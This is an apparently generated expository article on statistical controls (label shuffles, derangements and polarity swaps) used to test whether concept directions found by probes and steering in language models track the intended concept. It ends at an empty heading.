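# Label shuffles, derangements and polarity swaps as tests of concept directions in language models

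## Concept directions and the three questions the controls ask

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal space along which a concept such as truth, sentiment or harmfulness appears to vary. Researchers use these directions to detect the concept in a text and to push a model's output towards or away from it. They usually find a direction by comparing examples that have the concept with examples that lack it. The two groups nearly always differ in other ways too, so a direction that separates true statements from false ones may in fact separate "Yes" from "No". Three kinds of control experiment help check whether a direction tracks the intended concept. Researchers shuffle the labels of the examples, reassign pairs so that no item keeps its own partner (a derangement), or exchange the two poles of the contrast (a polarity swap).

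### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates these lists in turn, mixing in information from other tokens, and the model uses the final list to compute probabilities for the next token. The list for a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, or several thousand dimensions in current models. Researchers commonly read the hidden state at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text.

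A direction is a vector w in the same space as the hidden state h. Projecting h onto w means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products, which gives a single number, the score w·h. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) splits a hidden state into a part along the direction and a part perpendicular to it. If w has length one, the score measures the part along the direction. A larger score should mean more of the concept.

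Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions u and v align. It is the dot product u·v divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In thousands of dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is almost always close to 0. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) drew 320 random directions in the model Qwen3-14B, and their cosines with one fixed direction had a standard deviation of 0.014.

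Some concepts have no direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They also argue that a claim about a direction is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. In one of their cases, linear classifiers fitted to a small model trained on games of Othello told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the researchers redefined the concept as whether a stone was "mine" or "yours".

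### Probes, steering and AUROC

The simplest way to compute a concept direction is the difference in means, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻, which is the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it in *The Geometry of Truth* to look for a truth direction. The main alternative is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts a label from hidden states. The weights of a linear probe also form a direction.

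*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why the two recipes often disagree. "The direction of truth" can mean either the line perpendicular to the boundary between true and false states or the line along which a false state must move to become a true one. If another feature overlaps with truth, a good classifier tilts its boundary to avoid the interference, and the two lines then point in different directions.

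The second meaning matters for steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best probe was never the best steering direction, and directions nearer to the difference in means worked better for steering. The sign can also differ between detecting a concept and steering with it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors, in the outputs of a model's attention heads, that score high on texts with the concept but suppress the concept when added.

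Researchers often judge a score by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, which takes as much information as ranking correctly. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.079 for a truth axis fitted on affirmative statements and applied to negated ones. The axis separated true from false statements very well but ranked them in reverse.

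### Eight statements with two coordinates

A toy dataset of eight statements, four true and four false, illustrates the controls. Each statement is followed by a question and its correct answer, as in "Paris is in France. Is this correct? Yes" or "Paris is in Spain. Is this correct? No". Suppose the hidden state after the answer has only two coordinates. The first is truth, +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is the answer word, +g for "Yes" and −g for "No", where the positive number g is the strength of the answer word relative to truth. Because every answer is correct, the two coordinates always have the same sign, so every true statement has the state (1, g) and every false one has (−1, −g).

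The difference in means is v = (1, g) − (−1, −g) = (2, 2g). True statements score 2 + 2g² on it and false ones −2 − 2g², so for every g the true statement scores higher in all sixteen true-false comparisons and the AUROC is 1. But the cosine between v and the pure truth axis is 1/√(1 + g²), which is 0.71 at g = 1 and 0.32 at g = 3. At g = 3 the direction mostly tracks the answer word, and this can't be detected from the ordinary data.

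If the question changes to "Is this false?", the correct answer for a true statement is "No", its state becomes (1, −g), and its score on the old direction becomes 2 − 2g². With g = 0.5, the score is 1.5, which is still positive. With g = 3, the score is −16, and the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.

Real datasets have the same problem in milder form. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They noted that the two versions differ in their last word as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the word, they subtracted the average state of all "Yes" versions from the state of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". This works because "Yes" is right for some of their questions and wrong for others. It would fail on the toy data,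 where subtracting the average of the "Yes" states leaves (0, 0) and so removes the information about truth along with the word.

A confound is a property that varies with the intended concept and could explain the result. One example is the probability a language model assigns to a text. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlation became −0.63.

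### Where the sign of a direction comes from

The vectors v and −v lie on the same line and carry the same information, so which one counts as "towards truth" is a convention. In supervised methods, the labels determine the choice. If true statements are labelled 1 and false ones 0, the difference in means points from the false statements to the true ones.

Unsupervised methods have no such anchor. The best known, principal component analysis, finds the unit vector u along which the data spread most, by maximising the average of (u·x)². Squaring removes the sign, so u and −u do equally well, and *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) describes principal components as belonging to a line rather than a direction. Vicidomini proves a version of this for paired data. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two hidden states of pair i. The method finds the main axis of these differences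 from the matrix Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ. Exchanging "true" and "false" in a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, but the minus signs cancel in the product, so the matrix doesn't change. Swapping the labels within any set of pairs therefore gives the same axis, and the labels add only one bit, the choice between its two ends.

In practice, researchers set the sign themselves. *Representation Engineering* (2023) multiplies the first principal component by a sign that matches the labels. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) takes differences that should run from slow to fast thinking, averages their scores, and multiplies the component by −1 if the average is negative. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives each pair difference a random sign before the analysis, which does not change the resulting line.

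Other studies leave the direction's orientation open until the test. The method of Burns and colleagues finds two groups of answers without determining which group means "Yes", so they report the higher of the two possible accuracies. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) evaluates the method in the same way. This makes the estimate unsigned, so an accuracy of 6 percent is reported as 94 percent, no result can fall below 50 percent, and a control that reverses the ranking looks the same as one that changes nothing. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, avoids this by choosing the orientation on the training examples. That is the better practice for a polarity swap because a reversal on new examples stays visible.

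### Three questions

*Is there any association between labels and hidden states beyond what fitting produces?* With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Scoring on held-out examples removes most of this advantage, but some remains if the researcher also picks the layer that works best. Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within pairs and reran the whole analysis, including the choice among 29 layers. The average AUROC on held-out pairs was 0.588, well above the nominal chance level of 0.5 but far below the 0.938 with the real labels. A label shuffle provides a baseline called the null distribution, which is the spread of results when the tested association is absent.

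*Does the effect depend on the right pairing?* Many studies use pairs such as Vicidomini's "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", whose difference cancels the shared topic. Others match each test item with a hidden state taken from that same item. A derangement gives every item a different item's partner, which should weaken the effect if the match matters. This control is informative only where the result depends on individual pairs. Re-pairing true with false statements leaves a difference-in-means direction unchanged, because the average of the pair differences equals the difference of the two averages however the statements are paired. The toy dataset can't show an effect of re-pairing either, because neither of its coordinates represents the topic.

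*Does the direction follow the concept when the usual link between concept and wording is broken?* Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, looked for a direction for grammatical number (singular or plural) in training data where 95 percent of the singular subjects were simple phrases and 95 percent of the plural ones contained a relative clause. On test data with the same correlation, the difference-in-means direction was right 93.3 percent of the time. It scored 50.0 percent when the correlation was removed and 6.0 percent when it was reversed. A classifier that looked only for the relative clause would be expected to score 95, 50 and 5, so the "number" direction was in effect a clause direction. The states did contain grammatical number, since in GPT-2 a direction fitted to work across both sentence types still scored 84.5 percent on the reversed data. Because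 the labels and the states were truly associated, the error would have shown up only under the right kind of polarity swap, and not in a label shuffle or a held-out test with the old correlation.

The table sets out what each control removes. "Sound" means that the direction reflects the intended concept.

| Control | What it destroys | What it preserves | Prediction if the direction is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
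| Label shuffle | The link between each label and its hidden state | The hidden states, the number of each label, the fitting procedure | Results fall to the null distribution, and the original result lies far outside it |
| Derangement | The link between each item and its own partner | All items, all partners, the average of each group | An effect specific to the pairs disappears; a difference in means stays the same |
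| Polarity swap: label recoding | Nothing; the two codes trade places | All the data | v becomes −v, as it would for an unsound direction |
| Polarity swap: meaning reversal | The usual agreement between concept and answer word | The content that the model judges | Scores keep following the concept, and the AUROC stays above 0.5 |
| Polarity swap: vector negation | Only the sign of the steering vector | Its line and its length | The output moves the other way |
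| Polarity swap: mirrored situation | The usual agreement between the concept and one fixed behaviour | The vector and the way of adding it | The output follows the concept, even where that calls for the opposite behaviour |

The "preserves" column matters as much as the one before it, because a control can only rule out explanations based on what it preserves. Luo and colleagues explain this for steering. A random direction of the right size preserves only the original's scale. A stricter control is a direction rebuilt from the same pairs after a coin toss decides which member of each pair counts as positive. This also preserves the examples and the method of construction, but it can unintentionally preserve much of the original direction too.

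### Four kinds of polarity swap

Label recoding exchanges the codes 0 and 1 in the analysis. For a difference in means, this swaps the positive and negative examples, so the new direction is μ⁻ − μ⁺ = −(μ⁺ − μ⁻) = −v. In the toy dataset, (2, 2g) becomes (−2, −2g) for any g, and the direction would also reverse for random numbers with random labels. If the analyst recodes the labels for both fitting and scoring, the two reversals cancel and the AUROC doesn't change. Recoding them only for fitting turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. Any other outcome means there is a mistake in the code, such as a step that still reads the old label column. Recoding is therefore a quick and useful check of the software, but it doesn't test the concept. The inversion follows from the definition of the direction, so a paper can't use it as evidence for a truth direction.

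In meaning reversal, the researcher changes the prompt by negating the question or making "No" the correct answer, as in the toy question "Is this false?", without changing the content being judged. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) traces the idea to the balanced key of psychometrics, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach discussed in 1946. Researchers using a balanced key ask about the same content in both polarities to see whether the answer follows the content or the answer word. Unlike label recoding, meaning reversal has an outcome that isn't fixed in advance.

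In vector negation, a steering test, the researcher subtracts the direction instead of adding it. Label recoding produces the same vector, −v, but steering applies it while the model runs, and algebra does not guarantee how the output will change. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), a sentiment vector with its poles exchanged had a win ratio of 0.72 on negative prompts and 0.21 on positive ones, the reverse of the pattern for the original vector. Luo and colleagues also treat exact negation as a separate check from their randomised directions.

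A mirrored situation tests the same vector on a case where competing explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose that a direction meant to make a model truthful leads it to contradict users who are wrong. A direction for contradicting people would have the same effect. When the user is right, a truthfulness direction should lead the model to agree, while a direction for contradicting people should still lead it to disagree.

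"Polarity" has another meaning in this literature. Vicidomini, like others who study truth directions, uses it for the grammatical difference between affirmative and negated statements, and looks for a polarity direction as well as a truth direction.

### Separate origins and loose names

These controls come from several fields. Label shuffling is the permutation test from statistics. Derangements come from combinatorics and are used, for example, to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The analyst compares true pairs with mismatched ones, and *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) points out that an ordinary random permutation may leave some true pairs among the mismatched. The balanced key comes from questionnaire design. Researchers have borrowed freely from all these fields, and readers often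 can't tell from a control's name which link it breaks.

"Shuffled labels" is the least consistently used of the control names. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) permutes the training labels and keeps the test labels true. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shuffles only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, which preserves far more than an unrestricted shuffle does. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) renumbers the answer options separately within each training item. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) trains a probe on permuted labels and measures how well the probe lines up with a concept direction. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses "shuffle control" for a steering vector built from randomised labels. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) credits its shuffled-label control to a 2019 paper by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, but the control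 tasks in that paper were different. They gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred.

The terms for mismatched pairs are just as loose. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) uses "derandomized" for a scheme that reorders the pairs and then shifts one side along, so that no true pair remains. The paper distinguishes this from a full random permutation, which may leave some true pairs in place. *ReplayLens* (2026), a study of how AI agents use the outcomes of earlier actions, keeps the terms distinct and runs a label permutation and a comparison with deranged states as separate controls.

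The categories sometimes overlap. *AudioJev* (2026) trains a model on questions about sound recordings and rearranges the answer options so that every option changes place, which is a strict derangement. When a question has only two options, the only possible derangement is to swap them.

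## Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe

A label shuffle is a permutation test, which compares the real result with the null distribution. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace the idea to Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 assumed that the analyst would work through every possible relabelling. In 1957 Meyer Dwass examined drawing relabellings at random, which takes less computation. The test's p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the real one if the labels were unrelated to the hidden states.

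### The procedure

1. Choose the unit to shuffle. This is the smallest thing that could have received its label independently of the others, such as a statement, a pair, a scenario or a person.
2. Permute the labels among the units.
3. Refit everything that uses the labels, including the probe, any label-dependent scaling, the tuning of its settings and the choice of layer.
4. Score the refitted probe on held-out data with the original metric.
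5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times.
6. Compute p = (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is the number of shuffles whose result was at least as large as the real one.

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, followed these steps with three language models. They tested whether a hidden state shows that a piece of evidence favours a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it open or concerns a different question. Their training set held 144 prompts written from 18 scenarios. In each of 1,000 shuffles, they randomly permuted the four labels for each scenario, applied the same permutation to all eight of its prompts, refitted the classifier and scored it on 98 separate prompts. With the real labels, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the labels) was about 0.65 in every model. No shuffle reached the real score, so p was 1/1001.

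The comparison is fair only if step 3 allows the settings to be tuned to each set of shuffled labels, as they were to the real labels. When Kong and Li used the data to choose the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights), they repeated that choice for every shuffle. In their main tests, they didn't recompute the scaling of the hidden states for each shuffle because it doesn't use the labels.

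Thousands of probes can be refitted quickly with ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Florian Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses the fact that ridge regression's held-out scores are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix depends only on the hidden states and the data splits, so the researcher computes it once and then does one multiplication per shuffle. Braun estimates that this stage takes seconds on a laptop with 1,000 items per group, 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles. The method requires a penalty that doesn't change with the labels.

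### Seventy labellings and the smallest possible p

Suppose the direction (2, 2g) was fitted on other data and is tested on the eight toy statements, four true and four false. There are 8!/(4!·4!) = 70 ways to give four of them the label "true". If k of the true statements keep that label, the AUROC is k/4. Only the real labelling has k = 4 and an AUROC of 1, so the one-sided p-value from shuffling the labels is 1/70, or 0.014. This is the smallest p-value possible with eight statements, however strong the effect.

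Extra random shuffles don't lower this limit. Among 1,000 random relabellings, the real labelling appears about 14 times, so the formula gives roughly 15/1001, again about 0.015.

With larger datasets, the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Twenty shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048, and if one of them matches the real result, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), all five models reach the minimum for 200 shuffles, 1/201, so the p-values can't show which model has the strongest effect.

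The formula adds the ones because, if the labels are irrelevant, the real result is one more draw, equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. Phipson and Smyth show that analysts who report b/B instead, using 20 shuffles and a 5 percent threshold, would declare an effect in 2/21 of the cases where none exists, nearly twice the intended rate. The brain-imaging toolkit *MVPANI* computes b/B, which can be exactly zero.

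P-values of zero are most harmful when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and no real effects. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. A researcher who tests every neuron in a language model faces the same problem. With the right formula, using too few shuffles only makes real effects harder to detect.

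### Scoring on true or shuffled test labels

Researchers differ on whether to score a probe trained on shuffled labels against the true test labels or against shuffled ones, and the choice changes what is tested. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes between shuffling only the test labels, which tests the particular classifier already trained, and shuffling before training and repeating the whole procedure, which tests whether any classifier of this kind can learn the distinction.

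Kong and Li used another common design. They refitted the probe on shuffled training labels and scored it against the true test labels, as did *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). This tests whether the true training labels helped the probe predict the true test labels.

The toy data give a different p-value for each design. Refitting the difference-in-means direction on shuffled labels gives (k − 2)·(1, g), where k is again the number of true statements that keep their label. The table lists the AUROC for each k. "New statements" are another set like the original eight.

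| True statements that keep their label (k) | Labellings | Fixed direction, shuffled test labels | Refitted direction, new statements with true labels | Refitted direction, same statements and shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (real labelling) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **p of the real result** | | 1/70 = 0.014 | 17/70 = 0.24 | 2/70 = 0.029 |

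Scoring the refitted probes on the true test labels gives a p-value of 0.24, even though the original probe's result is perfect. The toy states all lie on one line, so a direction fitted after swapping the labels of one true and one false statement still points the right way, and its AUROC is the same because AUROC doesn't depend on the direction's length. The average score gap between true and false statements does depend on length, and using it would bring the p-value back to 1/70. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and directions fitted to shuffled labels rarely line up this well with the original direction. Still, when a few strong features dominate the data, a probe trained on random labels can align with one of them and get an AUROC well above or well below 0.5 on the true labels.

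The problem in the last column is different because exchanging all the labels also reverses the refitted direction. The two changes cancel, and the AUROC is again 1. The average over the 70 labellings is inflated to 0.63 because the probe is scored on its own training data, and scoring it on held-out data removes the inflation.

### Cross-validation

When examples are few, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, train on all but one, and test on the one left out, repeating this until each fold has been the test set. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) used simulations to compare several ways of shuffling labels with cross-validation. The only statistically valid one was to permute the labels of the whole dataset once per shuffle, then run the entire cross-validation with the permuted labels.

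The likely reason is that each example is used for training in some rounds and for testing in another. If the researcher shuffles only the training labels, the same example has a random label in training and its real label in testing. No single relabelled dataset would give it both, so the shuffled results don't vary as the results of a real analysis would if there were no effect. Shuffling only the training labels remains valid with one fixed split, because no example is used for both training and testing.

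Holding the fitted probe fixed also ignores the error from fitting it. Braun simulated data with no effect and compared two tests at a nominal 5 percent level. Resampling the test items with a fixed probe gave false positives in 3.0 to 8.7 percent of runs, while a permutation test that refitted the probe gave them in 2.0 to 2.5 percent.

### Searching over layers

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. The best of many chance results is better than a typical one, so the comparison has to use the best layer of each shuffle. If M is the highest score over all layers with the real labels, and M_b is the highest score over all layers in shuffle b, then p = (1 + number of shuffles with M_b ≥ M)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles.

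Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, give figures for this effect. They trained probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers in four language models, tested them on four writing styles, and retrained them on shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. The best shuffled layers averaged 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the style, and the highest reached 0.622. The real results, between 0.71 and 0.77, are well above all of these. But a real best-layer AUROC of 0.62 would look convincing if compared only with the 0.488 average, even though shuffled labels also produced a best layer that high.

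The same correction works for any setting chosen by its score. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten sizes of feature set. For each of 10,000 shuffles, the study added the highest of the ten accuracies to the null distribution, and it compared all ten real accuracies with that distribution. Kong and Li avoided the need for a correction by fixing the layer before they looked at the test results.

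### Exchangeability

A permutation test depends on exchangeability, which means that if there were no effect, every allowed reassignment of labels would be equally likely. Shuffling repeated samples from one source as if they were independent violates this condition.

If a dataset has ten paraphrases of each statement, spread at random over the training and test sets, a probe can score well on the test set by recognising statements and recalling their labels, without representing truth. Shuffling the labels separately for each paraphrase gives a single statement a mixture of labels, so recognition stops helping. The null distribution then settles around 0.5, and the real result looks highly significant. If the researcher instead gives all ten paraphrases of a statement the same shuffled label, recognition works as well as it did with the true labels. The null distribution rises with the real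 result, which reveals the problem. The best remedy is to also keep all versions of a statement on the same side of the split, as Mishra and colleagues did with the two answers to each question.

When all samples from a source share a label, the source is the correct unit to shuffle. When labels vary within each source, the researcher shuffles them within it. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), on checking Bayesian computations by simulation, uses labels that vary within batches. Valid p-values should be uniform when there is no effect, but shuffling across batches gave p-values that were not. Shuffling within each batch was valid.

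Restrictions like these reduce the number of possible labellings. Suppose the eight toy statements form four pairs, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", with exactly one true statement in each pair. Only 2⁴ = 16 labellings mark one statement per pair as true, so the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.014 to 0.0625 and no result can be significant at the 5 percent level.

### A worked case from brain recordings

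*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) applies label shuffles to networks trained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. As in work on language models, the networks stay fixed and a linear probe reads their internal states. The protocol's three other controls compare each network against stronger hand-designed features, a copy of itself with random weights, and a version adapted on scrambled labels.

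One task was to distinguish 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 23 with frontotemporal dementia, using 11,267 four-second segments. Every segment inherits its person's diagnosis, so Zare shuffled diagnoses among people. Shuffling people instead of segments greatly widens the range of AUROCs expected by chance. For fixed scores without ties, random labels give an AUROC with a standard deviation of √((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12·n₁·n₀)), where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. With 36 and 23 people, this is 0.078. Treating the segments as independent, in the same proportions, would reduce it to about 0.006, and a worthless AUROC of 0.52 would then appear more than three standard deviations above chance.

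The table gives four of Zare's results for the networks BIOT and REVE, each with 100 shuffles. The distance is the gap between the real AUROC and the null mean, in null standard deviations.

| Task and network | Real AUROC | Null mean ± SD | Distance | Shuffles at least as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure, REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 29 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 4.6 | 0 | 0.0099 |
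| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal, BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal, REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 1.4 | 9 | 0.0990 |

An AUROC has no fixed level at which it becomes significant, because each analysis has its own null distribution. In the last two rows, AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.670 fall on opposite sides of the 5 percent significance threshold. The real scores differ by only 0.017, but REVE's null distribution also has a higher mean and a wider spread. BIOT's probe scored individual segments, while REVE's used one average vector of 38,912 numbers per person.

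These results don't show that BIOT is the better network, because neither test compares the two. Only one and nine shuffles scored above the real labels, so another 100 shuffles could change both p-values noticeably. REVE's failure also doesn't apply to its main result on this task, an AUROC of 0.767, which came from segments rather than averages per person. A control only tests the analysis it repeats, so it is better to do what Zare did for seizures, which was to shuffle labels within each person and refit exactly the analysis behind the published score.

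### Error bars in small samples

The wide null distributions in the dementia tasks are normal for samples of this size. In *Cross-validation failure* (2017), Varoquaux used simulated data to compare cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on 10,000 new examples. When cross-validation used 100 examples, the error bars were about ±10 percentage points. They would be ±7 points even in the ideal case, where each prediction is an independent coin toss. Many studies calculate error bars from the spread between folds. Because the folds are not independent, this made the bars too narrow in the simulations, at best 0.7 times the proper width.

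Choosing the best of many methods also inflates accuracy, especially when the sample is small. Varoquaux took brain scans of one person viewing faces or places and inverted the labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50 percent. Almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing gave between 44 and 52 percent on all twelve sessions. On subsets of four sessions, some reached 71 percent. A researcher who tried every combination and reported the best would need to repeat that search in every shuffle, just as when choosing the best layer.

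### What a small p-value establishes

A small p-value from a valid shuffle shows that the probe does better with the real labels than the procedure does by chance, but not which property behind the labels the probe uses. In the toy data, the p-value is 1/70 for every value of g, whether the direction mostly tracks truth or mostly the answer word. Moving a label moves both properties together, so no relabelling can separate them.

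Zare's protocol includes a real-data example of this. Probes on all five networks identified which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000. With shuffled labels, the averages fell to between 0.488 and 0.506, so the result depended on the labels. But the datasets differed in equipment, electrode layout, processing, population and mix of diagnoses, and the shuffle could not show which of these differences the probes had used.

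The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues also did far better than their shuffled versions. Their average AUROC was 0.775 on new questions from the exam collection used for training. On a second collection of medical exam questions it was 0.561, and rewriting a sample of those questions in the style of the first collection did not bring it back up. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes rely partly on the dataset's structure and not on medical knowledge alone.

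## Shuffles that keep part of the structure

A free shuffle, in which any example can receive any label, can't separate the concept from its confounds. Restricting the shuffle so that the labels keep their link with the confound solves this. Probes trained on the shuffled labels can then use the confound too, and the probe trained on the real labels has to outperform them.

Suppose a dataset has 100 short statements, of which 80 are true, and 100 long ones, of which 20 are true. A probe that detects only length, scoring every short statement above every long one, has an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling the labels freely gives it an average AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so its real result is more than eight standard deviations above chance. If the researcher shuffles labels only among statements of the same length, every shuffle still has 80 true short statements and 20 true long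 ones, so the length probe scores exactly 0.80 each time, the same as its real result. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would exceed this null distribution, and length alone couldn't explain the difference.

### One random label for each word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced an early restricted design, the control task, for probes of grammar. The probes learned to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, using the vector that ELMo, an early language model, computes for each word in a sentence. A probe could do well by recognising words and memorising the usual tag of each. The control task assigns each word one random tag wherever it occurs, so if "run" draws the adjective tag, it is labelled an adjective everywhere. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

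They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results in percent for a linear probe and for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

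The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network is far better at memorising, so its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe may not reflect anything about ELMo. In another task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the large network did slightly better on random labels (93.0) than on real ones (92.3).

The control task reveals the difference between the linear probe and the large network because it gives every occurrence of a word the same tag. An ordinary per-example shuffle would give each occurrence its own random tag, so nothing a probe memorised in training would help on the test sentences. Every probe would fall to chance, and the linear probe and the large network would look equally selective.

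The control task gives each word a random tag, so the tag of "run" has nothing to do with how people use the word. This limits what selectivity can show, because a probe can be highly selective and still rely only on each word's usual part of speech. To test for this, a control would have to keep the usual tags and remove the influence of the sentence.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object both to the control task and to choosing probes by selectivity. Real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but the control task gives each word the same tag everywhere. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity favours probes that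 memorise badly, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues would instead use the most accurate probe available. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between the hidden states and the property. In theory a probe can only underestimate this quantity, so a better probe gives a closer estimate.

One alternative to the control task leaves the labels alone and degrades the hidden states. A control function replaces each vector with one that depends only on the word, and the "gain" is the extra information in the original vector. This tests whether the word alone is enough, an explanation that random tags leave open. The study that proposed this method compared the multilingual model BERT with fastText, word vectors that ignore the sentence. For part of speech, BERT had an advantage in only five of eleven languages, and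 it was always below 9 percent of the initial uncertainty about the tag.

The case for using the most accurate probe is weaker when the claim concerns a direction. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about BERT. They accept that researchers may really want to know how easily a probe can extract the information, but they do not define ease of extraction. A claim about a concept direction is a claim about ease of extraction, because it means that a linear readout is enough. This is a good reason to keep the probe linear.

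Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the same probe, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, to each layer of ELMo. Layer 0 contains word vectors that do not depend on the surrounding sentence. The last two columns give the description length, explained below, in thousands of bits.

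| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

Selectivity rises from layer 1 to layer 2 even though the probe's accuracy on the real task falls slightly. The increase comes entirely from the control task, where random tags are harder to learn from layer 2, probably because individual words are harder to identify. Hewitt and Liang had found the same pattern with linear probes, whose selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 while their accuracy fell from 97.2 to 96.6. Higher selectivity in a layer may therefore mean only that it retains less information about word identity.

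Voita and Titov keep the random tags but replace accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In the version shown here, sender and receiver train the same probe on a growing part of the data, and each new block of labels takes more bits the worse the probe predicts it. Labels therefore take few bits if the probe can learn their pattern from few examples. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags still need far fewer bits. Description length also changed little across ten probe settings, while accuracy was less stable.

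These objections rule out using selectivity alone to rank probes or layers. They don't affect the comparison between a probe's score and what the same probe, on the same layer, can achieve from a named alternative. Reporting both scores, not only their difference, shows readers which one has changed.

### Shuffling within positions

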